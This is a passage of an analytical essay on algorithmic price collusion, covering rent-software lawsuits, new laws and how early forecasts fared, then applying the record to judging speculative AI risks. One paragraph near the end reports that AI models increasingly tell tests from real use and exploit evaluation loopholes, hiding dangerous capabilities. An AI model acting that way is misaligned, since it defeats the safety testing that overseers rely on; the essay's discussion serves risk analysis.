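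Tenants in San Francisco, San Diego, Seattle and Philadelphia filed suits under these laws in July and August 2026, against landlords including Greystar and UDR. The city of Providence has also sued a landlord. Many landlords and vendors had already changed their software, so the cases may depend on exactly when each building stopped using private data. RealPage sued Berkeley, arguing that its ban violated free-speech rights, but dropped the suit for good in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the ban was constitutional.

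Connecticut's law bans setting rents with a "revenue management device" but allows public data, according to Baker McKenzie's *Connecticut passes state antitrust statute* (2026). New Jersey's governor signed a similar law, the FAIR Act, on 20 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. DLA Piper's *From rent to retail* (2026) notes that New Jersey treats information as nonpublic unless the public can get it for free. Mixing public and nonpublic data makes the whole set nonpublic. A vendor that buys rent data from a subscription database may therefore break the law, even though anybody could subscribe.

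These two laws mostly forbid using competitors' secrets to tell them how to price, which Ohlhausen thought was probably illegal already. Unlike older law, they do not require a plaintiff to show what the landlords understood about each other.

Bills were still pending in Massachusetts and Pennsylvania in August 2026. Colorado's legislature passed a bill on rent-setting software in 2025, but the governor vetoed it.

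In 2026, New Jersey and Maryland also restricted the use of personal data to set grocery prices. Those laws do not target collusion, but they could make it slightly easier if the CMA was right in 2018 that personalised prices make collusion harder.

U.S. Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act in 2024 and again in 2025. It would ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data and presume an agreement when competitors share such an algorithm. Neither version appears to have become law, and the second will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The presumption would settle nationally whether sharing a vendor that pools private data amounts to an agreement, which judges are still deciding case by case.

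### Europe

The European Commission addressed shared pricing software in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Under the guidelines, firms that feed confidential data into the same pricing tool may be exchanging it illegally, even if they never contact each other, and a firm is responsible for what its algorithm does. The guidelines explain how the Commission reads the existing ban on anticompetitive agreements and concerted practices, so they did not make anything newly illegal. They follow the same principle as the *Eturas* ruling, that competitors can collude through a third party's system.

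In Britain, the CMA changed its leniency policy so that firms can seek leniency for exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm. Such exchanges could already be illegal, so the change affects firms' incentive to confess. An explicit policy might help in cases like RealPage's, where landlords may not have thought they had anything to confess.

The CMA also offers up to £250,000 to people who report cartels, including algorithmic ones. These rewards could matter more than leniency, because former RealPage employees were among ProPublica's sources.

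According to the CMA, a firm may be breaking the law if it could reasonably expect a pricing recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody told it. In a 2017 note, the US agencies were more reassuring to firms that "unknowingly" bought the same software.

### What the measures cover

| Measure | Competitors' data | Scenario | New or restated |
|---|---|---|---|
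| California's AB 325 | Public and nonpublic | Messenger and hub-and-spoke | Mostly restated, but cases are easier to start |
| New York's rent law | Public and nonpublic | Hub-and-spoke, perhaps predictable agent | New, and partly blocked |
| Connecticut and New Jersey | Nonpublic, broadly defined in New Jersey | Hub-and-spoke | Largely restated, but with less to prove |
| City and county bans | Often nonpublic | Hub-and-spoke | Same, with large penalties |
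| Federal bill (not law) | Nonpublic | Hub-and-spoke | Would presume an agreement |
| EU guidelines of 2023 | Mainly nonpublic | Messenger and hub-and-spoke | Restated |
| UK leniency change | Nonpublic | Hub-and-spoke | Restated, with a new reason to confess |

### Self-taught collusion

None of these measures targets programs that learn to collude on their own. AB 325 does not affect firms that use their own proprietary pricing tools, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. If two shops bought the same learning program, it could count as a common pricing algorithm, but using it would be legal unless there was a conspiracy or coercion.

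New York's wording comes closer, perhaps by accident. Read literally, it could cover a landlord's own program that collects rents from two competitors and recommends a rent, even if no other landlord uses the program. It would then apply to the predictable agent and the autonomous machine in rental housing, whether or not the program had learned to collude. A court might well reject this reading, since the section's heading describes a rule about agreements not to compete. In addition, Judge Caproni blocked the provision that would make such a landlord liable.

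Even this reading would not cover a program that learns only from its own sales, like the UCB programs that kept prices high in Bichler and colleagues' simulations.

The CMA instead suggests that firms using language models to set prices consider explicitly telling the models not to collude. Firms may not keep such an instruction for long, because it cost the sellers most of their profit when Keppo and colleagues tested it.

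No legislature appears to have adopted Harrington's proposal to ban algorithms with specified collusive properties. The rules that can reach collusion that algorithms learn on their own apply to markets or prices, whatever software the firms use. In Britain, the CMA can address such collusion through its market investigations. In Germany, the noon rule and the duty to justify conspicuous gaps between fuel costs and prices apply whether a manager, a fixed rule or a learning program sets the price.

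## Which predictions held up

Most of the forecasts from 2015 to 2018 can now be checked against some evidence. In the table, "right" means that evidence from real markets or courts up to early December 2026 agrees with the claim, whether or not the forecaster had good reasons for it.

| Claim | Who made it | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vendors are the most immediate risk | CMA | Lawsuits over rents, hotels and petrol | Right |
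| A shared vendor raises prices | Ezrachi and Stucke | Rents about 1.4% higher | Right, but the effect is small |
| Software extends tacit collusion to five or six firms | Ezrachi and Stucke | Clear effects with two or three German petrol stations, mixed groups on Amazon | Plausible but not shown |
| Predictable software weakens competition without any contact | Ezrachi and Stucke | German margins and price resetting on Amazon | Mostly right, after price wars on Amazon |
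| Separate programs matter once they are advanced and widespread | CMA | Simple rules raised prices on Amazon | Right about widespread, wrong about advanced |
| Self-taught programs could collude in real markets | Ezrachi and Stucke, Harrington | Collusion in simulations, no confirmed real case | Unproven |
| Learning programs would struggle to collude | Schwalbe, Ittoo and Petit | Calvano and colleagues' simulations | Wrong in simulations |
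| Existing law is sufficient | US agencies, BIAC | Poster convictions, *Gibson*, new state laws | Right about agreements, doubtful elsewhere |
| Merger control guards against coordination without agreement | US agencies | RealPage's purchase of LRO went through | Poor so far |
| Leniency exposes cartels that use software | Ohlhausen | GB eye confessed, but journalists exposed RealPage | Right about secret deals only |
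| Collusion needs similar products and few sellers | Ohlhausen, BIAC and, mostly, Ezrachi and Stucke | Apartment rents | Too narrow for shared vendors |
| Confidential data decides whether a shared vendor is legal | Ohlhausen | American hotel and rental rulings | Mostly right |

### The harder verdicts

The forecast about five or six firms has gained a little support from the Netherlands and Belgium. *The Role of Secondary Algorithmic Tacit Collusion in Achieving Market Alignment* (Ezrachi and Stucke, 2024) cites a study by the economists Marcel Wieting and Geza Sapi of about 2,800 popular products on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in both countries. The price of the most prominent offer did not rise significantly when only one seller used a pricing service, but it rose when two did. A typical product had three to five sellers, which is closer to the forecast than the German petrol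 study got, but there is still no separate estimate for five or six.

Forecasters on both sides expected collusion mainly among few sellers of similar products, a mistake they could have avoided. Ezrachi and Stucke cite a 1977 analysis of cartels that prosecutors caught between 1910 and 1972. The median cartel had six members if it worked alone and fourteen if a trade association helped. Like a trade association, a software vendor can collect information from its clients and help them settle on terms. The study covers only cartels that were caught, but it suggested long before RealPage that a go-between lets larger groups coordinate.

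In 2017 Ezrachi and Stucke tied their warning about shared vendors to markets already susceptible to tacit collusion. By 2024 they thought a vendor could align many sellers even when their products differ and their prices are partly hidden. The rental evidence supports the newer view, but they adopted it after the RealPage lawsuits began, so it does not count as a successful forecast.

The claim that existing law is sufficient has two parts. The agencies were right about the first, that the law covered agreements and that independent price matching was legal. The second was Ohlhausen's expectation that such matching would break down by itself in most markets. Evidence from German petrol stations and Amazon makes that doubtful where there are only a few sellers.

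The Amazon case may show how far the law reaches when firms have no agreement. The judge let the FTC's claim about Project Nessie continue. According to Sethi, though, he treated it as the conduct of one firm, which the FTC Act covers only if the firm had an anticompetitive purpose. Sellers that adopt a price-matching rule for ordinary business reasons would probably not be liable.

The conclusion about merger control rests on one deal, the LRO purchase. Neither of the studies that looked for its effect on rents found a consistent one, so the review may have done no harm. The agencies have since changed their approach. Their merger guidelines of December 2023 list pricing algorithms among the things that make a market more open to coordination by helping firms observe their rivals. They had left that subject outside the scope of their 2017 note.

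### Camp by camp

The academics made the most accurate predictions about what software can do. They were right that it could weaken competition between firms that had no agreement, and they described the legal gap fairly well. Their cautious wording helped, since a forecast that most markets will be unaffected is hard to refute with evidence from one market.

Early writers also missed things. Repricing software on Amazon lowered prices before it raised them, and Brown and MacKay's work suggests that a shop can raise prices without any coordination if it reprices faster than its rivals. In 2017 the usual examples of competitors sharing a pricing vendor were Uber and petrol stations, although RealPage had been collecting landlords' private data for years. In 2018 Harrington thought autonomous collusion was "highly possible in the near future". Eight years later nobody has confirmed a case,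 either because he was too early or because nobody has been able to detect it.

The US agencies handled the law well but misjudged the research. They called collusion that algorithms learn on their own "too speculative to consider at this time", and less than two years later Calvano and colleagues produced it in a simulated market. The agencies could reply that they were talking about enforcement, and on that reading they have been right for nine years. But speculative questions often take little effort to study, and the agencies gave no reason for declining even to discuss this one.

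Q-learning programs did learn to collude, contrary to what the sceptical economists expected. But they needed far too many rounds for a real shop, so the sceptics were nearly right in practice. Schwalbe's advice that authorities should concentrate on abuse of dominance by large platforms also looks reasonable for 2018. The FTC's case against Amazon is of this kind and covers Project Nessie, a pricing algorithm, so following his advice would not have meant ignoring algorithms.

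### How the forecasters judged themselves

Business at OECD (BIAC) observed in *Algorithmic Competition* (2023), written for a meeting that June, that the number of actual cases "has not grown significantly" since 2017. It asked whether agencies were "missing" anything or whether the problems had taken longer to appear.

Renters had begun suing RealPage eight months earlier, and hotel guests had sued in Las Vegas that January. BIAC may have meant only decided cases, which would make the sentence defensible, since no American court had yet ruled on either dispute. But Spain's competition authority told the same meeting about a case it had already decided. Estate agents had used listing software that rejected any property with a commission below 4%, and the authority fined both the agents' franchisers and the IT companies that built the software.

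Whatever BIAC meant, its statement was soon out of date. Renters sued Yardi three months later, and the Justice Department sued RealPage the following year. Sethi also lists lawsuits over health insurance, potatoes, pork and poultry.

Business at OECD also argued that a program written to maximise one firm's profit is unlikely to protect a competitor's. But the programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations were instructed to maximise only their own profits and still kept prices high. Business at OECD thought that if separate programs did end up with similar high prices, the remedy would be price regulation, which is not the job of competition law. This is the same argument Ohlhausen made about the station owners, and it does not address Harrington's reply that a judge can order a firm to change its software.

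Ohlhausen and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the Bob test was "still apt" and that courts were following it. They disclosed in a footnote that their law firm, Wilson Sonsini, represents a defendant in the RealPage litigation. That interest is a reason to read them carefully, but court decisions have largely supported their conclusion. The Nevada judge in the Las Vegas case accepted a comparison between pricing software and a lawyer who gets better with each client without passing on anyone's secrets. Two years later, the Third Circuit quoted the Bob test in an opinion that favoured the hotel guests. Judges can use the test in favour of either side, so it helps identify which facts matter but is a poor predictor of who will win.

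They also admitted that the test "may reach its limit" with Project Nessie. Bob may look at public prices and respond to them, but he cannot watch as many prices as often as an algorithm can, and the FTC's complaint depends on that speed. They did not say which side should win, but they advised businesses to check for tools that do something "no human would be able to accomplish", a risk that the original test does not cover. That risk is closer to McSweeny's concern in 2017 that competition often depends on managers' limitations.

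Ezrachi and Stucke recalled in 2024 that "some expressed doubts" about their early warnings, and listed research that they thought answered those doubts. Much of it does, but they had also become more confident about older evidence. In 2017 they called the parallel petrol prices in Rotterdam anecdotal evidence. In 2024, citing press reports and their own earlier note, they wrote that the shared algorithm had softened competition there and raised prices.

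They also made a new forecast, which they call secondary algorithmic tacit collusion. In their hypothetical example, 100,000 petrol stations in the north-eastern United States pay four vendors to set their prices, with 25,000 stations per vendor. There are far too many stations to coordinate, but the four vendors might, because each can see the prices that the others recommend. If one vendor cuts its clients' prices in Boston, the other three can undercut those clients there and keep prices high elsewhere. The first vendor gains nothing and its clients lose profit, so it learns not to start price wars. This would be legal in both the United States and Europe because the vendors never have to agree on anything.

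Ezrachi and Stucke read the German petrol study as evidence of this, because several vendors were selling software in Germany. But the study did not show which vendor each station used, so the two stations in a town may have used the same one. The Bol.com result has the same weakness.

American rents provide a better test. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant evidence of coordination between users of YieldStar and users of LRO while rival companies owned the two programs. LRO's users had to collect competitors' rents by hand, which makes rents a less favourable market for the theory than petrol, but for now the best available evidence is against the theory.

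### What scoring cannot settle

Calibration is the match between how confident forecasters were and how often such forecasts came true. Measuring it requires probabilities, which almost no forecaster gave. The CMA came closest, forecasting that sustained collusion was "less likely than not" in highly competitive markets and in markets with very differentiated products, many competitors and low barriers to entry.

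The Brier score, a standard measure, shows how little that pins down. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. "Less likely than not" could mean 49% or 5%:

| What the CMA might have meant | Score if the event happened | Score if it did not |
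|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 |

It is also unclear whether the predicted event has happened. The CMA could say that apartments fall outside its description because they differ a lot and have many owners, although nobody can put up a new building quickly.

Other forecasts allow only rougher comparisons. Forecasts that ranked problems can be checked against the order in which those problems appeared. Hedges such as "perhaps" and "at this time" show who was cautious, though not by how much. Forecasts that stated conditions are more useful, because the predicted effect should appear where those conditions hold and not elsewhere. Ezrachi and Stucke's conditions fit the petrol market well but the apartment market badly.

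The known cases are also a biased sample. A shared vendor leaves contracts, advertising and former employees who talk to reporters, whereas two programs that have separately learned to match each other leave almost no evidence. Suppose each kind of software raises prices in 20 markets, and investigators find half of the shared-vendor cases but only one in 20 of the others. They will know of ten shared-vendor cases and one of the other kind, and will conclude that shared vendors are the main problem. Economists' searches of price data are less affected by this bias, and the German and Amazon studies found effects that no lawsuit had revealed.

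Settlements do not establish who was right, according to the official website for the renters' settlement, run by Angeion Group. A legal expert told Strupp that the court's approval was "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing. A company may settle because it broke the law or because a trial would cost more. The District of Columbia has also settled with two more landlords for $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*. The vendor Yardi won the first American case to reach a ruling on the evidence.

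A warning can look wrong in hindsight because people acted on it. There is little sign of this in the rental market. RealPage kept pooling landlords' data for years after Ohlhausen's 2017 speech about Bob, and began warning users about their conversations only after the press reports of 2022. The effect may be larger for self-learning programs, since a cautious firm could have read the warnings and kept to simpler software, but nobody appears to have measured it.

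### Did the British ranking do best?

The CMA ranked shared pricing vendors first among the collusion risks, and most of the lawsuits since then have involved them. The Justice Department later used two of the CMA's suggested checks in its complaint against RealPage, the vendor's market share and its use of clients' private data. Calder-Wang and Kim tested a third, joint profit maximisation.

The CMA has now opened a similar case, an investigation of Hilton, IHG, Marriott and the data company CoStar that began on 24 February 2026, according to its *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026). The CMA suspects that the hotel chains shared sensitive information through STR, CoStar's data analytics tool. It has not announced a finding, and the suspicion concerns shared data rather than recommended prices. The case is also weak support for ranking shared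 vendors as the most immediate risk, because an authority that holds this view will naturally investigate them.

Ohlhausen arguably predicted the law better than the CMA's economists, and her Bob analogy was a better guide to the American rulings. The CMA's *Pricing algorithms research, collusion and personalised pricing* (2018), the web page for its working paper, states that the paper contains no legal analysis. The economists wrote only that existing law "could be sufficient" for shared vendors if certain criteria were met.

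The academics' best argument is about timing. German petrol margins had probably started to rise by October 2018, when the CMA wrote that it was unclear how likely the predictable agent and autonomous machine scenarios were to occur. One of those scenarios was already happening if neighbouring stations used different vendors, but the CMA's ranking of the scenarios was right if they shared one.

The most immediate risk need not be the largest. When Amazon sellers adopted resetting, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%, compared with 1.4% for rents, although resetting is rare and part of its effect only reversed earlier price wars. The CMA took its scenarios from Ezrachi and Stucke, so its ranking left out higher prices without any collusion, a possibility that MacKay and Brown later raised with the CMA.

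Self-taught collusion has still not turned up in a real market, which supports the sceptical economists. This evidence does little to favour their view over the CMA's, though, because the CMA had ranked self-taught collusion below shared vendors as a risk. The CMA became more worried over time. Its *Algorithms*, published in 2021, called collusion "an increasingly significant risk" if more complex pricing algorithms became widespread.

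The CMA also had the advantage of writing last. By October 2018 its economists had read Ezrachi and Stucke, the OECD's papers and Schwalbe, and YieldStar had been recommending rents for more than a decade. The CMA's ranking was still the most useful forecast for an authority deciding where to look. Anyone who followed it in 2018 would have started with vendors like RealPage, four years before ProPublica reported on the company. The agency opened its own hotel investigation more than seven years after publishing the ranking.

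## What the record says about judging speculative AI risks

Governments now have to decide how to respond to AI dangers for which the evidence is mostly theoretical, as it was for self-taught collusion in 2017. The stakes are much higher than petrol prices, since these dangers include AI-assisted biological weapons and AI systems that nobody can control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its harms emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

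With pricing software, it was possible to err by regulating too early or by waiting too long. If legislators in 2018 had adopted the ban on exact price matching that Harrington offered as an illustration, they would have outlawed a practice that often helps customers and left RealPage's rent recommendations alone. But waiting was expensive too. Eight years passed between the Justice Department's clearance of RealPage's purchase of LRO and the proposed settlement. If Calder-Wang and Kim's 2019 estimate of the markup held throughout, renters paid roughly $10 billion extra.

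In 2018 an agency had a less burdensome option than a ban. It could have asked vendors whose data they used and how much of each market they priced, as the CMA's economists suggested.

### Ranking a warning by what is missing

The warning that algorithms will collude is too broad to judge. Ezrachi and Stucke made it more useful by splitting it into scenarios, and anyone could then have asked what conditions each one still lacked.

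| Scenario | What it still needed in early 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hub-and-spoke | Nothing, since RealPage already pooled landlords' data | Journalists exposed it in 2022 |
| Predictable agent | Several rivals in one market using such programs, as some German petrol stations had just begun to do | Margins rose about a year after all local stations had adopted |
| Autonomous machine | A program that learns fast enough for a real shop | Collusion in simulations, no confirmed real case |

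This method gives the right order without probabilities, but the list of missing ingredients has to be updated. In 2018, slow training seemed to rule out Q-learning programs for most shops. By 2024, the language models in Fish and colleagues' study needed only a page of instructions.

### When nobody is looking

Sceptics have often pointed to the small number of cases, as Business at OECD did in 2023. That number is reassuring only to the extent that investigators were likely to find collusion where it occurred.

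Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that separately bought pricing programs are colluding in some market, and investigators then find no evidence of it. If the investigators had a 90% chance of finding such collusion where it existed, the official should lower the estimate to about 4%. If they had only a 5% chance, the estimate should fall to about 29%. The German petrol stations suggest that detecting coordination between pricing programs is closer to the second case when the firms have no contact.

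The same reasoning applies to safety tests of AI models. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be. A catastrophe would be impossible to miss, so it is clear that none has happened, but this doesn't prove that the conditions for one are absent.

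### Did the exotic scenario hide the mundane one?

Self-learning pricing programs don't seem to have distracted the US agencies from RealPage, although the Justice Department cleared RealPage's purchase of LRO in the same year that competition authorities met to discuss algorithms. The US agencies had declined to discuss self-learning programs, so the subject can't have taken much of their time. By ProPublica's account, the merger staff were looking at a different question, whether the purchase would harm other software makers.

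Research on the exotic scenario also took few resources, since Calvano and colleagues were four economists working with a simulated market. The record supports only a weaker lesson, that officials who hear a strange warning should check whether a plainer version of the same danger already exists. In 2017, that would have meant looking for companies that already set prices for many competitors.

### How well experts forecast AI

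Ranking risks by which parts are still missing requires predicting when those parts will arrive, and experts have recently been poor at this. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, which the institute analysed in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

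AI's progress in mathematics surprised experts even more. In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Each of these famous problems carries a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd also cites a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median estimate for such a result was about 2054.

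Forecasters don't underestimate every technology. Experts in the 2022 tournament expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. According to Todd, most were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The sceptics about pricing software had a similarly mixed record.

People who expected very fast progress made smaller errors. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within about two years. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers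 deliberately slow down. The most bullish of them had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Policies tied to one date would need rewriting each time such estimates change.

One proposed solution is to trust the people with the best short-term forecasting records, but so far those records have been little help in deciding whose fears about long-term risks to believe. Nobody can yet score a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, which would show who understands near-term progress. In the 2022 tournament, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and people's views on long-term risks. That finding is provisional because it rests on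 only 38 answered questions.

### Resilience or earlier action

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think policymakers should rely less on such forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its economic effects to take decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, and they expect people to stay in control of AI.

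Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true probability might be zero and research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the earth, but the true chance was either zero or 100%, and further observations resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own, a speculative risk. By their definition, self-taught collusion was speculative in 2017, and Calvano and colleagues had answered part of the question by the end of 2018. The US agencies treated "too speculative" as a reason not to discuss the subject, but it was a good reason to commission a study.

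Narayanan and Kapoor also reject calculations that multiply the probability of an AI catastrophe by the harm it would do. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but AI catastrophes have no comparable history, and estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They recommend resilience instead, meaning preparations that limit the damage whatever happens. Their examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reports of harm and more technical expertise in government. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they added that resilience also matters for diffuse harms, and a 1.4% markup spread over millions of flats is one.

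The pricing cases give some support to this list. Former RealPage employees helped expose the company, and only someone able to read Yardi's source code could show that the renters had misunderstood its software.

Derek Thompson, an American journalist, accepts that AI will change the economy slowly but wants stronger action on its dangers. He argues that risks can emerge that even the developers did not expect, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that such restrictions come before any proven harm and fall on toolmakers instead of the people who misuse the tools. They also think restrictions would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the best ones.

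Their reply is weaker on misuse than on jobs. They concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption, the main reason to expect gradual economic change, doesn't protect against cyberattacks. They say the US government has done little about resilience so far. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and if resilience takes years to build, a few months' delay could be worthwhile.

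*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* notes that on 12 June 2026 the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models already on the market. In a survey that had closed two days earlier, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

### Paying for evidence early

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much proof leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. They point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for better evidence delayed regulation and protected industry. They want the first AI rules to help people find and study risks, and list 15 goals for doing so.

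Business at OECD made a milder version of that argument in 2017, when it opposed requiring firms to publish their pricing algorithms, even though publication was one way to get the missing evidence. The group's worry about trade secrets was reasonable, but requiring firms to show regulators the code confidentially would have dealt with most of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make gathering evidence a main goal of policy. They complain that a leading database of AI incidents relies on news reports and that little is known about how attackers use AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will measure AI's progress and effects, including whether AI can carry out open-ended AI research. Measurement also has support from people who disagree with them about almost everything else in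 this debate.

But measuring an effect does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Economists first reported the German petrol results in 2020, and six years later outsiders still don't know which stations use which software.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The harm from price collusion is limited, because no seller gains by charging more than the monopoly price. Self-taught collusion would hurt customers about as much as any other kind, so the CMA could rank the scenarios by likelihood without much risk of neglecting the worst one. AI risks vary far more in severity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion. Even if AI progresses slowly, the same experts gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

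If the smaller event has a 62% chance of killing 1,000 people, its expected toll is 620 deaths. A 1% chance of losing 800 million people has an expected toll of 8 million. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that 1%, and the forecasting results give them some reason to. But even if the figure is a thousand times too high, the catastrophe's expected toll is still larger, at 8,000. Likelihood may be a sensible guide to which risks to examine first, but deciding how much to spend on them also requires considering how many people they could kill.

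Splitting a warning into steps can also make the risk look smaller than it is. If a disaster needs five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the total chance is about 3%. But if one advance in AI would supply all five, the chance is close to 50%. The missing parts of the pricing scenarios were fairly separate, whereas a more capable general-purpose model could supply several of the steps to a disaster at once. The surveyed experts seem to think something like this, since they put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress.

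Economists could measure the harm from pricing software because sellers change prices constantly in thousands of places, which allows comparisons between towns with and without the software. Researchers can't study AI catastrophes this way because there won't be thousands of them to compare. They have to measure what models can do and whether safeguards work, and governments need to decide beforehand which results would make them act. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how the companies plan to manage risks as their models improve, but most such measures are voluntary.

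Price fixing is also easier to put right. A court can order a vendor to change its software, and renters can get some money back, although the settlements cover only a small part of the estimated extra rent. The US has had a law against price fixing since 1890 and has two agencies to enforce it, yet it took three years after ProPublica's article to reach a proposed settlement with RealPage. The delay could be longer for newer AI risks without such a law, which is an argument for building expertise in advance.

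Finally, algorithmic collusion is only one case, and it is interesting partly because its later history is known. The precedents in the wider debate have the same problem. Casper and colleagues chose tobacco and fossil fuels, where the warnings were right. Kapoor and Narayanan chose the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which would have held back online banking and which the government eventually abandoned. If two of ten comparable warnings had come true, counting algorithmic collusion as another true warning would raise the rate from 20% to 27%, and counting it as false would lower the rate to 18%. It could count either way, because a shared vendor probably raised rents, but nobody has confirmed algorithms learning to collude on their own in a real market.

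The rule about missing cases holds up best against these objections, because it follows from probability and doesn't depend on what happened with RealPage. The argument for early measurement is nearly as strong, because studies are most useful before a harm becomes irreversible, and only the effort of a few studies is wasted if the risk turns out to be zero. Ranking risks by what they still need works for deciding which to investigate first, as long as someone keeps the ranking up to date. The objections leave good reason to check mundane risks too, but not to put them ahead of exotic ones. The pricing record doesn't show that attention to one kind came at the expense of the other, and the largest AI risks may be among the exotic ones.
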